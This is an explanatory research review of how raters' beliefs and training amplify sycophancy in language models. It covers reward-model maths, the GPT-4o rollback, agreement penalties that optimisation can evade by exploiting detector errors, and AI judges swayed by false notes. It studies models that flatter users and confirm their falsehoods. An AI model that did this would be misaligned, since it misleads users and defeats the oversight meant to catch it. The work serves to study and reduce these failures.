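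If a quarter of independent raters hold the misconception, the confirming response wins 37.5% of comparisons, so the data favour the correction overall. Independent raters would favour the falsehood overall only if more than about 43% of them believed it, since 0.2 + 0.7*s* passes 0.5 at that point. But nearly everyone who states the misconception in a prompt believes it. If they rate the responses themselves, *s* is close to 1 and the confirming response wins about 90% of the time.

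The choice of rater therefore matters most for beliefs that few people hold. For a conspiracy theory that 5% of people believe, the confirming response would win 23.5% of comparisons if independent raters judged them and 90% if the people who wrote the prompts did. For a mistake that 90% of people make, using independent raters would help little, because the confirming response would still win 83% of comparisons.

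The same numbers show why author-coupling would produce sycophancy and not just a model with wrong beliefs. Some users will state the truth in their prompts, and one response will then agree with them while the other defends the misconception. Under the same assumptions, people who know the truth choose the true response 80% of the time, and people who hold the misconception choose it 10% of the time. The table shows how often the response that agrees with the user wins if a quarter of people hold the misconception.

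| What the prompt states | Author rates | Independent rater |
|---|---|---|
| The misconception | 90% | 37.5% |
| The truth | 80% | 62.5% |

Independent raters favour the true response in both rows. Authors favour whichever response agrees with them, so a reward model could predict most of their choices just by checking for agreement. Balancing the prompts would not fix this because, as Shapira and colleagues point out, a reward model can learn to reward agreement even from a dataset that includes both sides of an issue.

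The table also shows that an overall preference for agreement can be misleading. If a quarter of the prompts state the misconception, independent raters prefer the agreeing response in about 56% of all comparisons, even though they reject the falsehood more often than not. Someone who saw only that figure could wrongly conclude that these raters encourage sycophancy.

The 90% figure is probably too high for many real prompts. People who ask an AI about a belief are often unsure of it and want to know if they are wrong. In Chatbot Arena, when users made an invalid claim but seemed open to criticism, the gap was −3.5 points, so voters slightly preferred the less agreeable response. Some people also test the model with claims they don't believe, and they may be especially pleased when it corrects them.

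Shapira and colleagues did not test the conjecture. They scored responses with existing reward models, which can show a preference for agreement but not whether it came from prompt authors or independent raters. The test with 266 misconceptions used independent crowdworkers but had no group of believers rating responses to their own prompts.

The closest thing to a test is comparing the three datasets in the Meta study. Chatbot Arena's voters typically write their own prompts, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe hh-rlhf's crowdworkers as choosing responses as if they had written the requests. Both datasets show a stronger preference for agreement than Community Alignment does, as the conjecture predicts. But the datasets also differ in their topics, how defensive the users were and the instructions to raters. Community Alignment's developers also deliberately sought people with diverse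 values, which might have weakened the preference for agreement regardless of who wrote the prompts.

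## How can training turn a small tilt in the data into a habit of confirming falsehoods?

If raters prefer a confirming answer to a correcting one 60% of the time, the trained model may confirm the falsehood more or less often than that, depending mainly on how often it did so before training and how hard its developers optimise it. Shapira and colleagues worked out this relationship mathematically for an idealised version of training.

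### From comparisons to rewards

Developers commonly fit reward models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which assumes that raters' choices depend only on the difference between two responses' rewards:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

Here *r* is the reward, and σ turns the difference into a probability, as before. Turned round, the formula gives the difference in reward as the logarithm of the odds:

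*r*(A) − *r*(B) = log[P / (1 − P)]

If raters choose A 60% of the time, the odds are 1.5 to 1, so A's reward is higher by log 1.5, or about 0.41. If they choose it 99% of the time, the difference is about 4.6. A few lopsided comparisons can therefore outweigh many close ones.

To learn whether raters favour confirming a falsehood, the reward model needs mixed pairs, in which one response confirms it and the other corrects it. Shapira and colleagues summarise raters' preferences on a prompt *x* with the mixed-pair bias statistic:

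*B*(*x*) = average over mixed pairs of log[P(confirming preferred) / P(correcting preferred)]

They compare it with the mean reward gap:

Δ(*x*) = average reward of confirming responses − average reward of correcting responses

If the data were unlimited and the raters' choices fit the Bradley-Terry formula exactly, the reward model would have the same tilt as the raters.

Raters' real choices may not fit the formula. They might usually prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, which no set of rewards can represent. Shapira and colleagues constructed an example in which *B* is 0.32 but the reward gap is −0.07. They also prove that a large enough *B* guarantees a positive gap if the reward model predicts raters' choices well. For example, when raters' true preferences and the model's predictions all lie between 10% and 90%, a *B* of log 1.5 guarantees a positive gap if the predictions for mixed pairs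 are off by less than about 3.6 percentage points on average.

### From rewards to behaviour

Developers next train the AI system to produce responses with high rewards, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the idealised version, the probability of each response *y* after training is proportional to

(probability before training) × e^(β*r*(*y*))

where β is the strength of optimisation. Let *A* be 1 if a response confirms the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that

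change in confirmation rate = Cov(*A*, e^(β*r*)) / average of e^(β*r*)

with the covariance and the average taken over the original model's responses. Training therefore makes confirmation more common exactly when confirming responses have a higher average value of e^(β*r*) than correcting ones. For weak optimisation, the change is roughly β*p*(1 − *p*)Δ, where *p* is the original confirmation rate, so its direction depends only on the sign of the mean reward gap.

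Suppose the original model confirms a falsehood 30% of the time, and raters prefer the confirming response in 60% of mixed pairs. For simplicity, suppose also that all confirming responses have the same reward, as do all correcting ones. The reward gap is then log 1.5, and training at strength β multiplies the odds of confirmation by 1.5^β. At strength 1, the odds rise from 30 to 70 to 45 to 70, or a rate of about 39%. At strength 5, the multiplier is about 7.6 and the rate is about 76%. The table gives the results for other starting points.

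| Raters prefer confirming response | Confirmation rate before training | After, strength 1 | After, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 39% | 76% |
| 60% | 1% | 1.5% | 7% |
| 60% | 0.1% | 0.15% | 0.8% |
| 40% | 30% | 22% | 5% |

The 76% in the first row is well above the raters' 60%. Strong optimisation can make a model give an answer almost every time even when only a modest majority of raters prefer it, because always giving that answer earns more reward than giving it 60% of the time.

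Training has little to amplify in a model that almost never confirms the falsehood to begin with. Shapira and colleagues say that the effect practically disappears when a model is confident in its own knowledge regardless of what the user thinks. This holds for weak optimisation, but strong optimisation still makes confirmation seven times as common in the second row of the table. The protection is also probably weakest for common misconceptions, which the original model may share with the raters.

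These strengths don't correspond to any particular company's training. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a strength of 5 means little unless you know the scale of the rewards.

Researchers often study optimisation with a simpler method called best-of-*N*, in which the model writes *N* responses and the reward model picks the one with the highest reward. In the example, every confirming response outranks every correction, so the method picks a confirming response whenever the model writes at least one. That happens 51% of the time with two responses, 76% with four and 94% with eight. Because only the ranking matters, these figures would be the same if raters preferred the confirming response by 51% to 49%. In practice, rewards also vary within each kind of response, so the size of the gap between the two kinds affects the result.

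### Rare responses can change the direction

The example assumes constant rewards. When rewards vary, a majority preference for confirmation doesn't guarantee a positive reward gap, as Shapira and colleagues show with a case like this one. Suppose that nine in ten confirming responses win 60% of their comparisons with corrections, but the tenth is so bad that it wins only 1%. Raters still choose the confirming response in 54% of comparisons. But the average log-odds are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model gives corrections a higher reward on average.

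The negative gap lowers the confirmation rate only if optimisation is very weak, below a strength of about 0.1 in this example. Stronger optimisation removes the bad confirming responses and makes the other confirming responses more common.

Rare corrections that raters strongly prefer are a better safeguard. Suppose the confirming responses again all have the same reward, and they beat ordinary corrections 60% of the time. But one correction in fifty is excellent and beats the confirming responses 90% of the time. The table compares the three cases, each starting from a 30% confirmation rate.

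| Invented case | Raters prefer confirming response | Mean reward gap | After, strength 1 | After, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rewards | 60% | +0.41 | 39% | 76% |
| One in ten confirming responses is very bad | 54% | −0.09 | 37% | 75% |
| One in fifty corrections is excellent | 59% | +0.35 | 34% | Under 0.1% |

In the last case, training first makes the model confirm falsehoods more often and then nearly stops it from doing so, because strong optimisation concentrates on the few responses with the highest rewards. Neither the raters' majority preference nor the average reward is enough to predict what a strongly optimised model will do. The excellent corrections help only if the original model sometimes writes them.

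### Measuring the tilt

Shapira and colleagues tested how often public reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. In some prompts, the user asks a quiz question and tentatively suggests a wrong answer, such as that muscle can turn into fat without exercise. In others, the user challenges the model's earlier answer by asking, "Are you sure?" For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 responses by instructing a model to support the user and 64 by instructing it to be accurate and correct mistakes. Three reward models, which their developers had trained on human comparisons, then scored the responses.

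The agreeing responses had the higher average reward on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. The figure was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had nearly twenty times as many parameters as the smallest. A reward model with no preference would be expected to favour agreement on about half of the prompts, so these models leaned towards correction. But a model optimised against their rewards could still learn to confirm many falsehoods.

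The instructions may have affected more than agreement. One told the model not to acknowledge that the user could be wrong, which probably made its responses more assertive and encouraging. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may come from a preference for that style. Also, not every prompt contains a falsehood. In one, the user asks, "What is your favorite color?" and suggests blue, and rewarding agreement there seems harmless.

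They then tested whether the reward gap predicts behaviour. A separate model, which they had not instructed to agree with or correct the user, wrote several responses to each prompt, and they kept the one the reward model scored highest. Choosing from more responses made agreement with the user more common where the gap had favoured agreement, and less common where it had favoured correction.

This confirms the predicted direction, but the test was not very demanding because the same reward model measured the gap and picked the responses. The prediction could fail only if the instructed responses did not represent the other model's unprompted responses well, or if a few unusual rewards outweighed the average.

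### Claude 2's reward model

Sharma and colleagues found that optimisation can reduce some kinds of sycophancy while increasing others. They used the reward model from Claude 2's training, which Anthropic had trained on a mixture of human and AI judgments, to pick the best of up to 32 responses by an earlier Claude model. The chosen responses were less likely to adopt a wrong answer that the user had suggested, or to repeat a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

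During Claude 2's own training, however, the model became more likely to repeat mistakes about poems and to praise arguments that users said they liked. The researchers don't explain why mistakes about poems became less common with best-of-*N* but more common with training. The reason may be that best-of-*N* picks among responses to the test question itself, whereas training changes the model using many other prompts. A habit that earns reward on those prompts could then carry over to questions about poems.

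Optimisation also helped less than it could have. When the researchers added a request for honest answers, and a promise to provide them, before the conversations being scored, the same reward model picked less sycophantic responses. It could therefore distinguish more sycophantic responses from less sycophantic ones to some extent, but normally gave the difference too little weight.

In another test, Sharma and colleagues instructed a model to agree with users' misconceptions and sampled 4,096 responses for each one. Some responses corrected the user anyway. For the hardest misconceptions, the response that Claude 2's reward model scored highest was still sycophantic about 75% of the time. A hypothetical judge that always preferred the truth would have picked a sycophantic response about 25% of the time, presumably because none of the 4,096 responses was truthful in those cases. So for about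 half of the hardest misconceptions, a correction was available but the reward model scored a sycophantic response higher. Picking by reward still reduced sycophancy overall, because the model had been instructed to be sycophantic.

### Training with a deliberately tilted judge

Bhattacharjee and colleagues tracked how a tilted reward affects a model during training, using an AI judge instead of human raters. They chose 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, from a list of 3,602 because these were likely to make the judge favour sycophancy. For each value, a language model wrote one scoring guide that emphasised it and another that emphasised its opposite. With the guide that emphasised social harmony, the judge had to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

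The researchers trained copies of Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model from Meta, for 1,000 steps with each guide. They then counted how often each copy agreed with claims in test prompts when it should have objected.

| Guide used in training | Inappropriate agreement |
|---|---|
| Emphasised the value | 39.88% |
| Neutral | 37.89% |
| Emphasised the opposite | 36.93% |

The difference between the first and last rows is 2.95 percentage points. It was 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500, so it was still growing when training stopped. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values. With 20 randomly chosen values, some guides made inappropriate agreement more common and others made it less common.

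An increase of 3 points is modest, given that the researchers had picked the values to produce an increase and some guides openly discouraged correction. It is hard to compare with the 9-point increase in the worked example, because Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't set out to match any particular reward gap or strength of optimisation. The training method, GRPO, also treats rewards differently from the idealised theory. It compares several responses to the same prompt and measures, in standard deviations, how far each one's reward is from the group's average. Even a tiny reward for agreement therefore becomes a full-sized training signal if the responses differ only in how much they agree with the user, but it hardly matters if they differ in many other ways.

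The experiment shows that training can amplify a preference for agreement in the reward, but it gives little evidence of how large that preference is when the reward comes from ordinary human raters.

### The GPT-4o rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days because it was too sycophantic. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and that the model's responses had become "overly supportive but disingenuous".

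On 2 May, OpenAI published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and said that user feedback can sometimes favour more agreeable responses.

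A new reward can push a model towards confirming falsehoods without being very biased. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary reward favours correction by 0.3 and a new reward from user feedback favours confirmation by 0.5. If the primary reward has 90% of the weight, the total favours correction by 0.22. If each has half of the weight, the total favours confirmation by 0.10, so further optimisation pushes the model towards confirmation even though neither reward has changed.

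Before release, OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but none of the required tests measured sycophancy, and OpenAI went with the users' favourable response.

The people who rate ChatGPT's responses are usually the ones who wrote the prompts, so this was a form of author-coupled labelling. The outcome fits the conjecture that such labelling encourages sycophancy, but it is weak evidence. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and thought several changes had acted together, including changes to how the model used its memory of past conversations. It published no figures separating the effect of the ratings from that of the other changes.

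OpenAI's account doesn't show that users rewarded false claims because they already believed them, either. It describes a model that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. A user can enjoy being called brilliant without already believing it.

### Subtracting a penalty for agreement

In theory, developers can stop training from amplifying a tilt even if they can't remove it from the data. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty λ from the reward of any response that agrees with a user's false belief:

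corrected reward = *r* − λ*A*

They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common:

λ = max{0, (1/β) log(*m*₁/*m*₀)}

Here *m*₁ is the original model's average value of e^(β*r*) for confirming responses, and *m*₀ is the average for correcting ones. In the example with constant rewards, the penalty is log 1.5 at any strength, which cancels the reward gap. The penalty changes the result of ordinary training less than any other way of preventing an increase. But it only prevents an increase, so a model that confirmed a falsehood 30% of the time before training still does so afterwards.

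The penalty depends on detecting agreement reliably. Suppose the detector in the example misses one in five confirming responses, perhaps because they endorse the falsehood only by implication. With a penalty of log 1.5 and optimisation at strength 5, training makes the missed responses much more common. The model then confirms the falsehood about 50% of the time, but the detector flags only about 17% of responses, down from 24% before training. A developer who relied on the detector would think the penalty had worked. Shapira and colleagues warn that optimisation may exploit a detector's systematic errors in this way.

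The penalty is supposed to apply only when the user is wrong, so developers need a way to tell which beliefs are false as well as a way to detect agreement. If they rely on raters who share a user's misconception, the penalty won't apply when the model confirms it. Penalising all agreement instead may teach the model to object when users are right.

Shapira and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar penalty, though they did not test their own. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity, to detect signs of sycophancy in a reward model. They subtracted the probe's score from the reward and used the result to pick the best of up to 32 responses about each of 300 poems. They measured sycophancy by how much more often the model gave warmer feedback when the user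 claimed to like a poem than when they claimed to dislike it. As the number of responses to pick from increased, this difference grew with the ordinary reward but shrank with the penalty.

That is encouraging evidence that a penalty can work, but on a different problem. Whether muscle turns into fat is a matter of fact in a way that a poem's quality is not, so the test did not require the penalty to distinguish true beliefs from false ones. Picking from 32 responses is also a limited test of whether a model can learn to evade the probe during long training. Papadatos and Freedman caution that probes can be brittle, and they left the penalty's effect on the model's general performance for later work.

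## What reduces the effect of evaluators' beliefs?

A penalty for agreement changes a model's rewards only after raters' beliefs have influenced the data. Developers can also act earlier, by changing how each evaluator works, choosing different raters or interpreting the ratings differently. Some replace human evaluators with AI judges, which have their own biases. Researchers have tried few of these remedies on flawed AI rationales, so most of the evidence comes from other tasks.

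### Considering the opposite

An evaluator who considers the opposite asks how she would judge the same reasoning if it had led to the other conclusion. Suppose an AI argues that new cycle lanes made a town safer because accidents fell in the following year. An evaluator who is a keen cyclist might accept this argument. If she imagines the AI arguing that the lanes made the town less safe because accidents rose, she will probably object that one year of data is weak evidence, and then notice that the objection applies to the original argument too.

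In *Considering the opposite*, Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984) tested the technique in two experiments, one on how people judge new evidence about social issues and one on how they test their impressions of someone's personality. In both, telling people to consider the opposite, or giving them material that made the opposite possibility more obvious, reduced bias more than telling them to be as fair and unbiased as possible. People who think they are already being fair may not know what to change, and considering the opposite gives them something specific to do.

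Later results on considering the opposite are mixed. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?* describes abundant laboratory evidence, mostly from students, that it reduces confirmation bias and overconfidence. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection* reports smaller and less consistent effects on anchoring. Among people who had seen a high anchor, those who considered the opposite rated a supplier's cost performance at 5.75, compared with 6.21 for those who did not, but their ratings of its service did not change significantly. The effects that did appear were about a third of a standard deviation and were significant only in one-sided tests.

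*What happened and what proves you wrong?* (2026) tested related instructions in an experiment on police investigations with 293 participants. The researchers encouraged some people to focus on the evidence instead of a particular suspect, some to try to prove themselves wrong, and some to do both. None of these instructions made people judge an innocent suspect's guilt more accurately, although nearly all participants passed the attention checks. The researchers suspect that the instructions were too brief, and that demanding instructions may even push people back towards intuition.

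A reminder at the top of a rating form is therefore probably not enough. Having evaluators write an objection to every rationale would be more thorough, but it takes time and may only make them stricter about everything. Similarly, in the oversight experiment that showed people an AI's arguments for both answers, they trusted the AI less whether it was right or wrong.

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

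An evaluator who records her own judgment before seeing the AI's answer can't anchor that judgment on it. The record also shows what she believed beforehand, which anyone measuring confirmation bias needs to know.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tried this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers from the start. The other eight made a provisional diagnosis before seeing the AI's answers and could then revise it. The last two rows of the table cover only the findings on which the researchers expected radiologists to disagree least.

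| | AI shown from the start | AI shown after a first diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Final diagnosis matches the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Radiologist reports a finding the AI flagged | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI is right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI is wrong | 62% | 66% |

Judging first seems to have made the radiologists somewhat more independent of the AI, which helped when it was wrong and hurt when it was right. Overall accuracy was almost the same (90% for those who judged first, 91% for the others). The 4-point advantage when the AI was wrong is no larger than its margin of error. Fogliato and colleagues summarise earlier experiments with laypeople, some of which found that judging first made no difference, while others found that it reduced reliance on wrong advice.

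The radiologists who judged first hardly ever changed their minds. They revised 70 of 10,560 diagnoses, or about 5% of those that had contradicted the AI. They should probably have revised more. On a yes-or-no question, exactly one side is right whenever the two disagree. The AI was right about 94% of the time and these radiologists about 90%, and they ended up disagreeing on 11% of findings, so the AI must have been right in roughly two thirds of those disagreements. (The standard of truth was a majority vote of other radiologists, who often disagreed among themselves.)

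Still, committing to a first answer may not be what made the radiologists stick to it. Those who saw the AI's answers from the start also disagreed with it on 9% of findings, so radiologists in either group would probably have made many of the unrevised diagnoses.

Having evaluators judge before they see the AI's answer does less to prevent false confirmation, because the AI can still agree with a mistake they have already committed to. Only five of the 70 revisions were to diagnoses that the AI had agreed with, although the same rounded figures imply that the radiologists and the AI were both wrong on about 250 findings.

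Recording a first judgment added little time here, since both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image. But the radiologists who recorded one found the AI less useful, and were less likely to want a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. An organisation could send disagreements to a second evaluator who has seen neither answer, rather than let the first evaluator settle them. It could also send a random sample of agreements, since mistakes the first evaluator shares with the AI would appear only there.

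### Hiding the conclusion

If belief in a conclusion makes evaluators lenient about the steps, they could judge the steps without seeing the conclusion. For example, GPT-3 explained the conclusion that Newsmax planned to expand by saying that Newsmax had supported Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Someone who saw only those two premises and had to say what followed would be unlikely to give that conclusion.

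This remedy seems not to have been tested directly on AI rationales, but it has indirect support. Koehler found that scientists' beliefs affected their broad judgments of a study, such as its overall methodological quality, more than their judgments of specific points. Scientists also routinely hide information from themselves for a similar reason. Drug Discovery and Development's *Scientists Exaggerate Results Without Blind Trials, Study Claims* (2015) describes a review of 900,000 experiments in which unblinded experiments produced results 27% stronger than blinded ones. But the two groups may have differed in other ways, and measuring a sample is different from judging an argument.

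Hiding the conclusion should make believers and doubters accept flawed rationales equally often, but it could also increase the total number accepted. In the invented table at the start, people accepted an average of 40% of flawed rationales. If people with no opinion accept 25%, hiding the conclusion would lower that average. If they accept 55%, hiding it would remove the bias but raise the average, because doubters would become less careful.

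Hiding the conclusion from an evaluator prevents her from using her knowledge that it is false, which is legitimate evidence of an earlier error. She also has to see the conclusion eventually to judge whether the steps support it. One solution is to record her verdict on each step, then reveal the conclusion and record any changes. The first verdicts are the better measure of the reasoning, because after the reveal she will probably look for further errors mainly when she dislikes the conclusion. But even before she sees the conclusion, she can often guess it from the premises. For example, a rationale that begins with the side effects of a vaccine is unlikely to end by recommending it.

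### Changing what the AI explains

Designers can also change the explanation. Ha and Kim compared four debiasing conditions and three types of explanation, and measured people's trust in an AI and their confirmation bias towards it. Giving people information beforehand reduced the bias. Explanations in words produced more trust than visual ones and were especially useful to people who decided quickly.

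More trust is an improvement only if the AI deserves it. The experiment also concerned bias towards AI systems, so it is weak evidence on whether advance information would help someone who holds a firm belief about the subject. Bauer and colleagues (2023) found that people use explanations to revise their understanding of how things work, but that confirmation bias affects those revisions, so misconceptions can persist and even accumulate. An evaluator who sees hundreds of explanations a week might therefore become more biased with practice.

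### Panels of raters

Independent labelling stops people from rating responses to their own prompts, but independent raters have beliefs too. Developers can recruit a panel with mixed beliefs and use the majority's judgment.

Suppose raters choose between a true response and one that repeats a falsehood. Those who believe the falsehood choose the true response 30% of the time, and everyone else chooses it 80% of the time. If a share *s* of raters believe the falsehood, a rater picked at random chooses the true response with probability

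0.3*s* + 0.8(1 − *s*) = 0.8 − 0.5*s*

The table shows how often the majority of a randomly picked panel chooses the true response.

| Raters who believe the falsehood | One rater | Panel of 5 | Panel of 25 | Panel of 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 55% | 59% | 69% | 84% |
| 80% | 40% | 32% | 15% | 2% |

The first row might describe a political rumour that appeals to half of the population. A panel of 25 believers would choose the true response only about 2% of the time, while 25 non-believers would nearly always choose it. In a mixed panel, the opposed beliefs largely cancel out, leaving the true response with a small advantage that grows with the number of raters.

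The second row describes a misconception that most people share. Too few raters hold the opposing belief to cancel its effect, so a larger panel is more reliably wrong. With these numbers, panels help when fewer than 60% of raters believe the falsehood; above that share, they do harm. Training a reward model on the individual choices doesn't avoid the problem, because extra ratings would only measure the raters' bias more precisely.

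Balancing a panel by politics or nationality helps only if it brings in people who know the claim is false. If a misconception is common across those groups, developers have to suspect it and then hire experts, who cost more.

Panels also work less well if their members have seen the same AI suggestion. The radiologists agreed more when they saw the AI's answers from the start (a kappa of 0.55, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) than when they judged first (0.49). Some of the extra agreement came from following the same AI. Collecting first judgments may therefore be more useful for a panel than for a single evaluator, because an organisation can combine the judgments before the AI has influenced them.

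### Interpreting the ratings

Developers who already have preference data can sort the comparisons by whether the user's claim is valid, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues did to measure raters' preference for agreement. They could then keep raters' choices where the user is right and send the rest to experts, which requires far less expert work than having experts rate everything. Like the penalty for agreement, this fails when the person judging the claims shares the user's misconception.

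Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose correcting for what evaluators believed when they gave their ratings. They cite an earlier experiment in which an AI had to make a simulated robot hand grasp a ball. Evaluators watching a video sometimes approved when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked like a grasp. If developers know what the evaluators thought they saw, they can interpret the approval as approval of grasping rather than of hovering in front of the ball.

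In the mathematical version, every piece of behaviour has certain features, and the evaluator attaches a value to each:

evaluator's score = sum of (how much of each feature she believes is present × its value to her)

true value to her = sum of (how much of each feature is really present × its value to her)

Suppose a rater cares about accuracy and courtesy and holds a misconception. She scores three responses, and developers know what she believed about each.

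| Response | What she believes | Her score | What is true | True value to her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politely confirms her misconception | Accurate, courteous | 5 | Inaccurate, courteous | 1 |
| Bluntly corrects it | Inaccurate, blunt | 0 | Accurate, blunt | 4 |
| Politely gets an unrelated fact wrong | Inaccurate, courteous | 1 | Inaccurate, courteous | 1 |

The third row shows that courtesy is worth 1 point to her, so the first row implies that accuracy is worth 4. She should have preferred the blunt correction by her own values, and developers can reward it even though she gave it no points.

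They could not have worked this out without the third response. A score of 5 for a response that seemed both accurate and courteous fits someone who cares only about accuracy, only about courtesy, or about some mix of the two. Lang and Forré characterise exactly when this ambiguity remains. For example, it disappears if every combination of features that could really occur is a weighted sum of the evaluator's beliefs about the behaviour she sees.

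It is hard to find out what the evaluator believed. Lang and Forré show that developers don't need an exact model of her beliefs, as long as their model can represent everything the exact one could. They suggest building it from the internal representations of a language model adapted to mimic evaluators, but the proposal is preliminary and the paper is purely theoretical.

A wrong model of a rater's beliefs could do more harm than having no model. If the rater in the example was right, the developers' calculation would give a reward of 4 to a false correction that she had rightly rejected. A company convinced that its raters are mistaken could overrule them in this way whenever they disagreed with it.

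### AI judges and their own beliefs

AI judges are cheaper than people, and developers already use them widely. Training inclines them to treat some claims as true and others as false, though they don't have political loyalties in the way people do. Zahraei, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Prior Beliefs Prejudice LLM-as-Judge* that these inclinations affect how AI judges rate arguments.

The researchers asked 15 language models to rate the persuasiveness of arguments from 1 to 7. In one example, a model rated "Drinking bleach can cure COVID-19" 1 and "Drinking bleach cannot cure COVID-19" 6. It described the second sentence as relying on evidence, although the sentence contained none. Human raters gave both sentences 1. For 12 of the models, negating a harmful claim raised its average score by 0.8 to 2.6 points.

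Zahraei and colleagues tried four prompts, including one that told the models to judge rhetoric regardless of whether they agreed, but none removed the bias for harmful claims or misinformation. In 88% of the cases where a model gave a bare assertion a high score (5 or more), it wrote in its explanation that the argument lacked evidence.

A true claim may well be more persuasive than a false one, so the models might have been responding to the truth rather than to their beliefs. To rule this out, the researchers invented a person, Dr Soriel Anvik, and trained a small model on 1,002 documents praising him. Its score for the sentence "Soriel Anvik is smart" rose from 1 to 6. Training on critical documents had the opposite effect. The average shifts were smaller, between about 1 and 1.7 points, and individual scores seem to have been erratic, since "Soriel Anvik is compassionate" scored 7 before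 the critical training. But the averages moved in the expected directions, and the truth about Dr Anvik can't explain this because he doesn't exist.

The bias also appeared when models judged essays, but its size varied greatly between models. Among well-written essays with the same structure, Gemma 2 9B scored those with a harmful conclusion 3.4 points lower, while Llama 3.1 8B scored them only 0.24 points lower. Choosing the judge model carefully may therefore reduce the bias more than rewording its instructions.

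Preference training may make the problem worse. Tülu 3's gap for misinformation grew from 2.44 to 3.29 points when its developers trained it directly on preference data. If a model like this then judges responses for the next model's training, it could pass on the beliefs of the raters it was supposed to replace.

Letting an AI judge reason before it answers, or look things up, doesn't reliably reduce the effect of its beliefs either. In *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wan, Jia and Li (2025) estimated three small models' beliefs from the probabilities the models gave each answer before reasoning. When a model started with a strong belief, it tended to write shorter reasoning, give fewer grounds for rejecting the alternatives and keep its initial answer, even if it was wrong. This may help explain why reasoning raised one model's score on mathematical problems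 from 22% to 34% but slightly lowered its score on common-sense questions, where it more often had a confident initial answer.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave more capable judges tools for checking an AI agent's work. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved correctly, and it passed the work. When the researchers added a false note saying that a domain expert had found some requirements unmet, the judge again confirmed the rows but failed the work. Notes like this overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts. When the two Claude models in the study changed a correct verdict, they had usually investigated, reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note.

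In this study, the researchers gave the judges the prior belief, so the result resembles people's trust in an authority more than the effect of a belief learned in training. The result is still relevant to the common practice of passing one evaluator's notes to the next. Simple countermeasures reduced the harmful changes, but also made the judges ignore notes that would have corrected their mistakes.

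Replacing people with AI judges replaces one set of priors with another. This is worthwhile where the AI's beliefs are more accurate than people's, as they probably are on whether bleach cures COVID-19. It is most dangerous where the judge and the AI it checks have learned the same mistake, which is likely if they come from the same company or learned from similar data. Using AI systems to argue both sides doesn't remove their priors. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, found that models persuaded an AI judge more often when they defended positions they already favoured.

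AI judges are much easier to test than people. Researchers can show a judge the same argument with opposite conclusions thousands of times, without one trial affecting the next. They can then measure its bias on a topic before relying on it there.

### Reasoning with marked errors

To test whether a remedy helps people notice flaws, researchers need rationales whose flaws they already know. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides five datasets of long answers in subjects such as medicine, mathematics, programming and Lojban. Experts checked the answers, and the datasets include the location or a description of the error for most of the flawed ones. In the surgery collection, experts judged 2,282 individual sentences.

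With these datasets, evaluators can be scored on whether they say a flawed answer is flawed and on whether they identify the same error as the expert. A remedy that only makes evaluators more suspicious could raise the first score without raising the second. The moral-verdict experiment measured only the first score.

Part of the programming dataset consists of arguments that reach the right conclusion about whether a program works but give the wrong reason. For example, the argument might be that a program fails because of rounding, when the real fault is that it can't handle an empty list. An evaluator who knows that the program fails still has to read the argument to find the mistake. The other flawed answers mostly reach wrong conclusions, so anyone who knows the right answer can reject them without finding the error.

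FindTheFlaws wasn't designed to study prior beliefs, and few people have strong beliefs about topics like Lojban grammar or surgical technique. To study them, researchers could give participants a belief first, as in the experiment on cold-blooded dinosaurs, or write similar material about subjects on which people already disagree. They would also need to check the scoring, because a Claude model decided whether a description of an error matched the expert's, and the model's own beliefs could affect the results.
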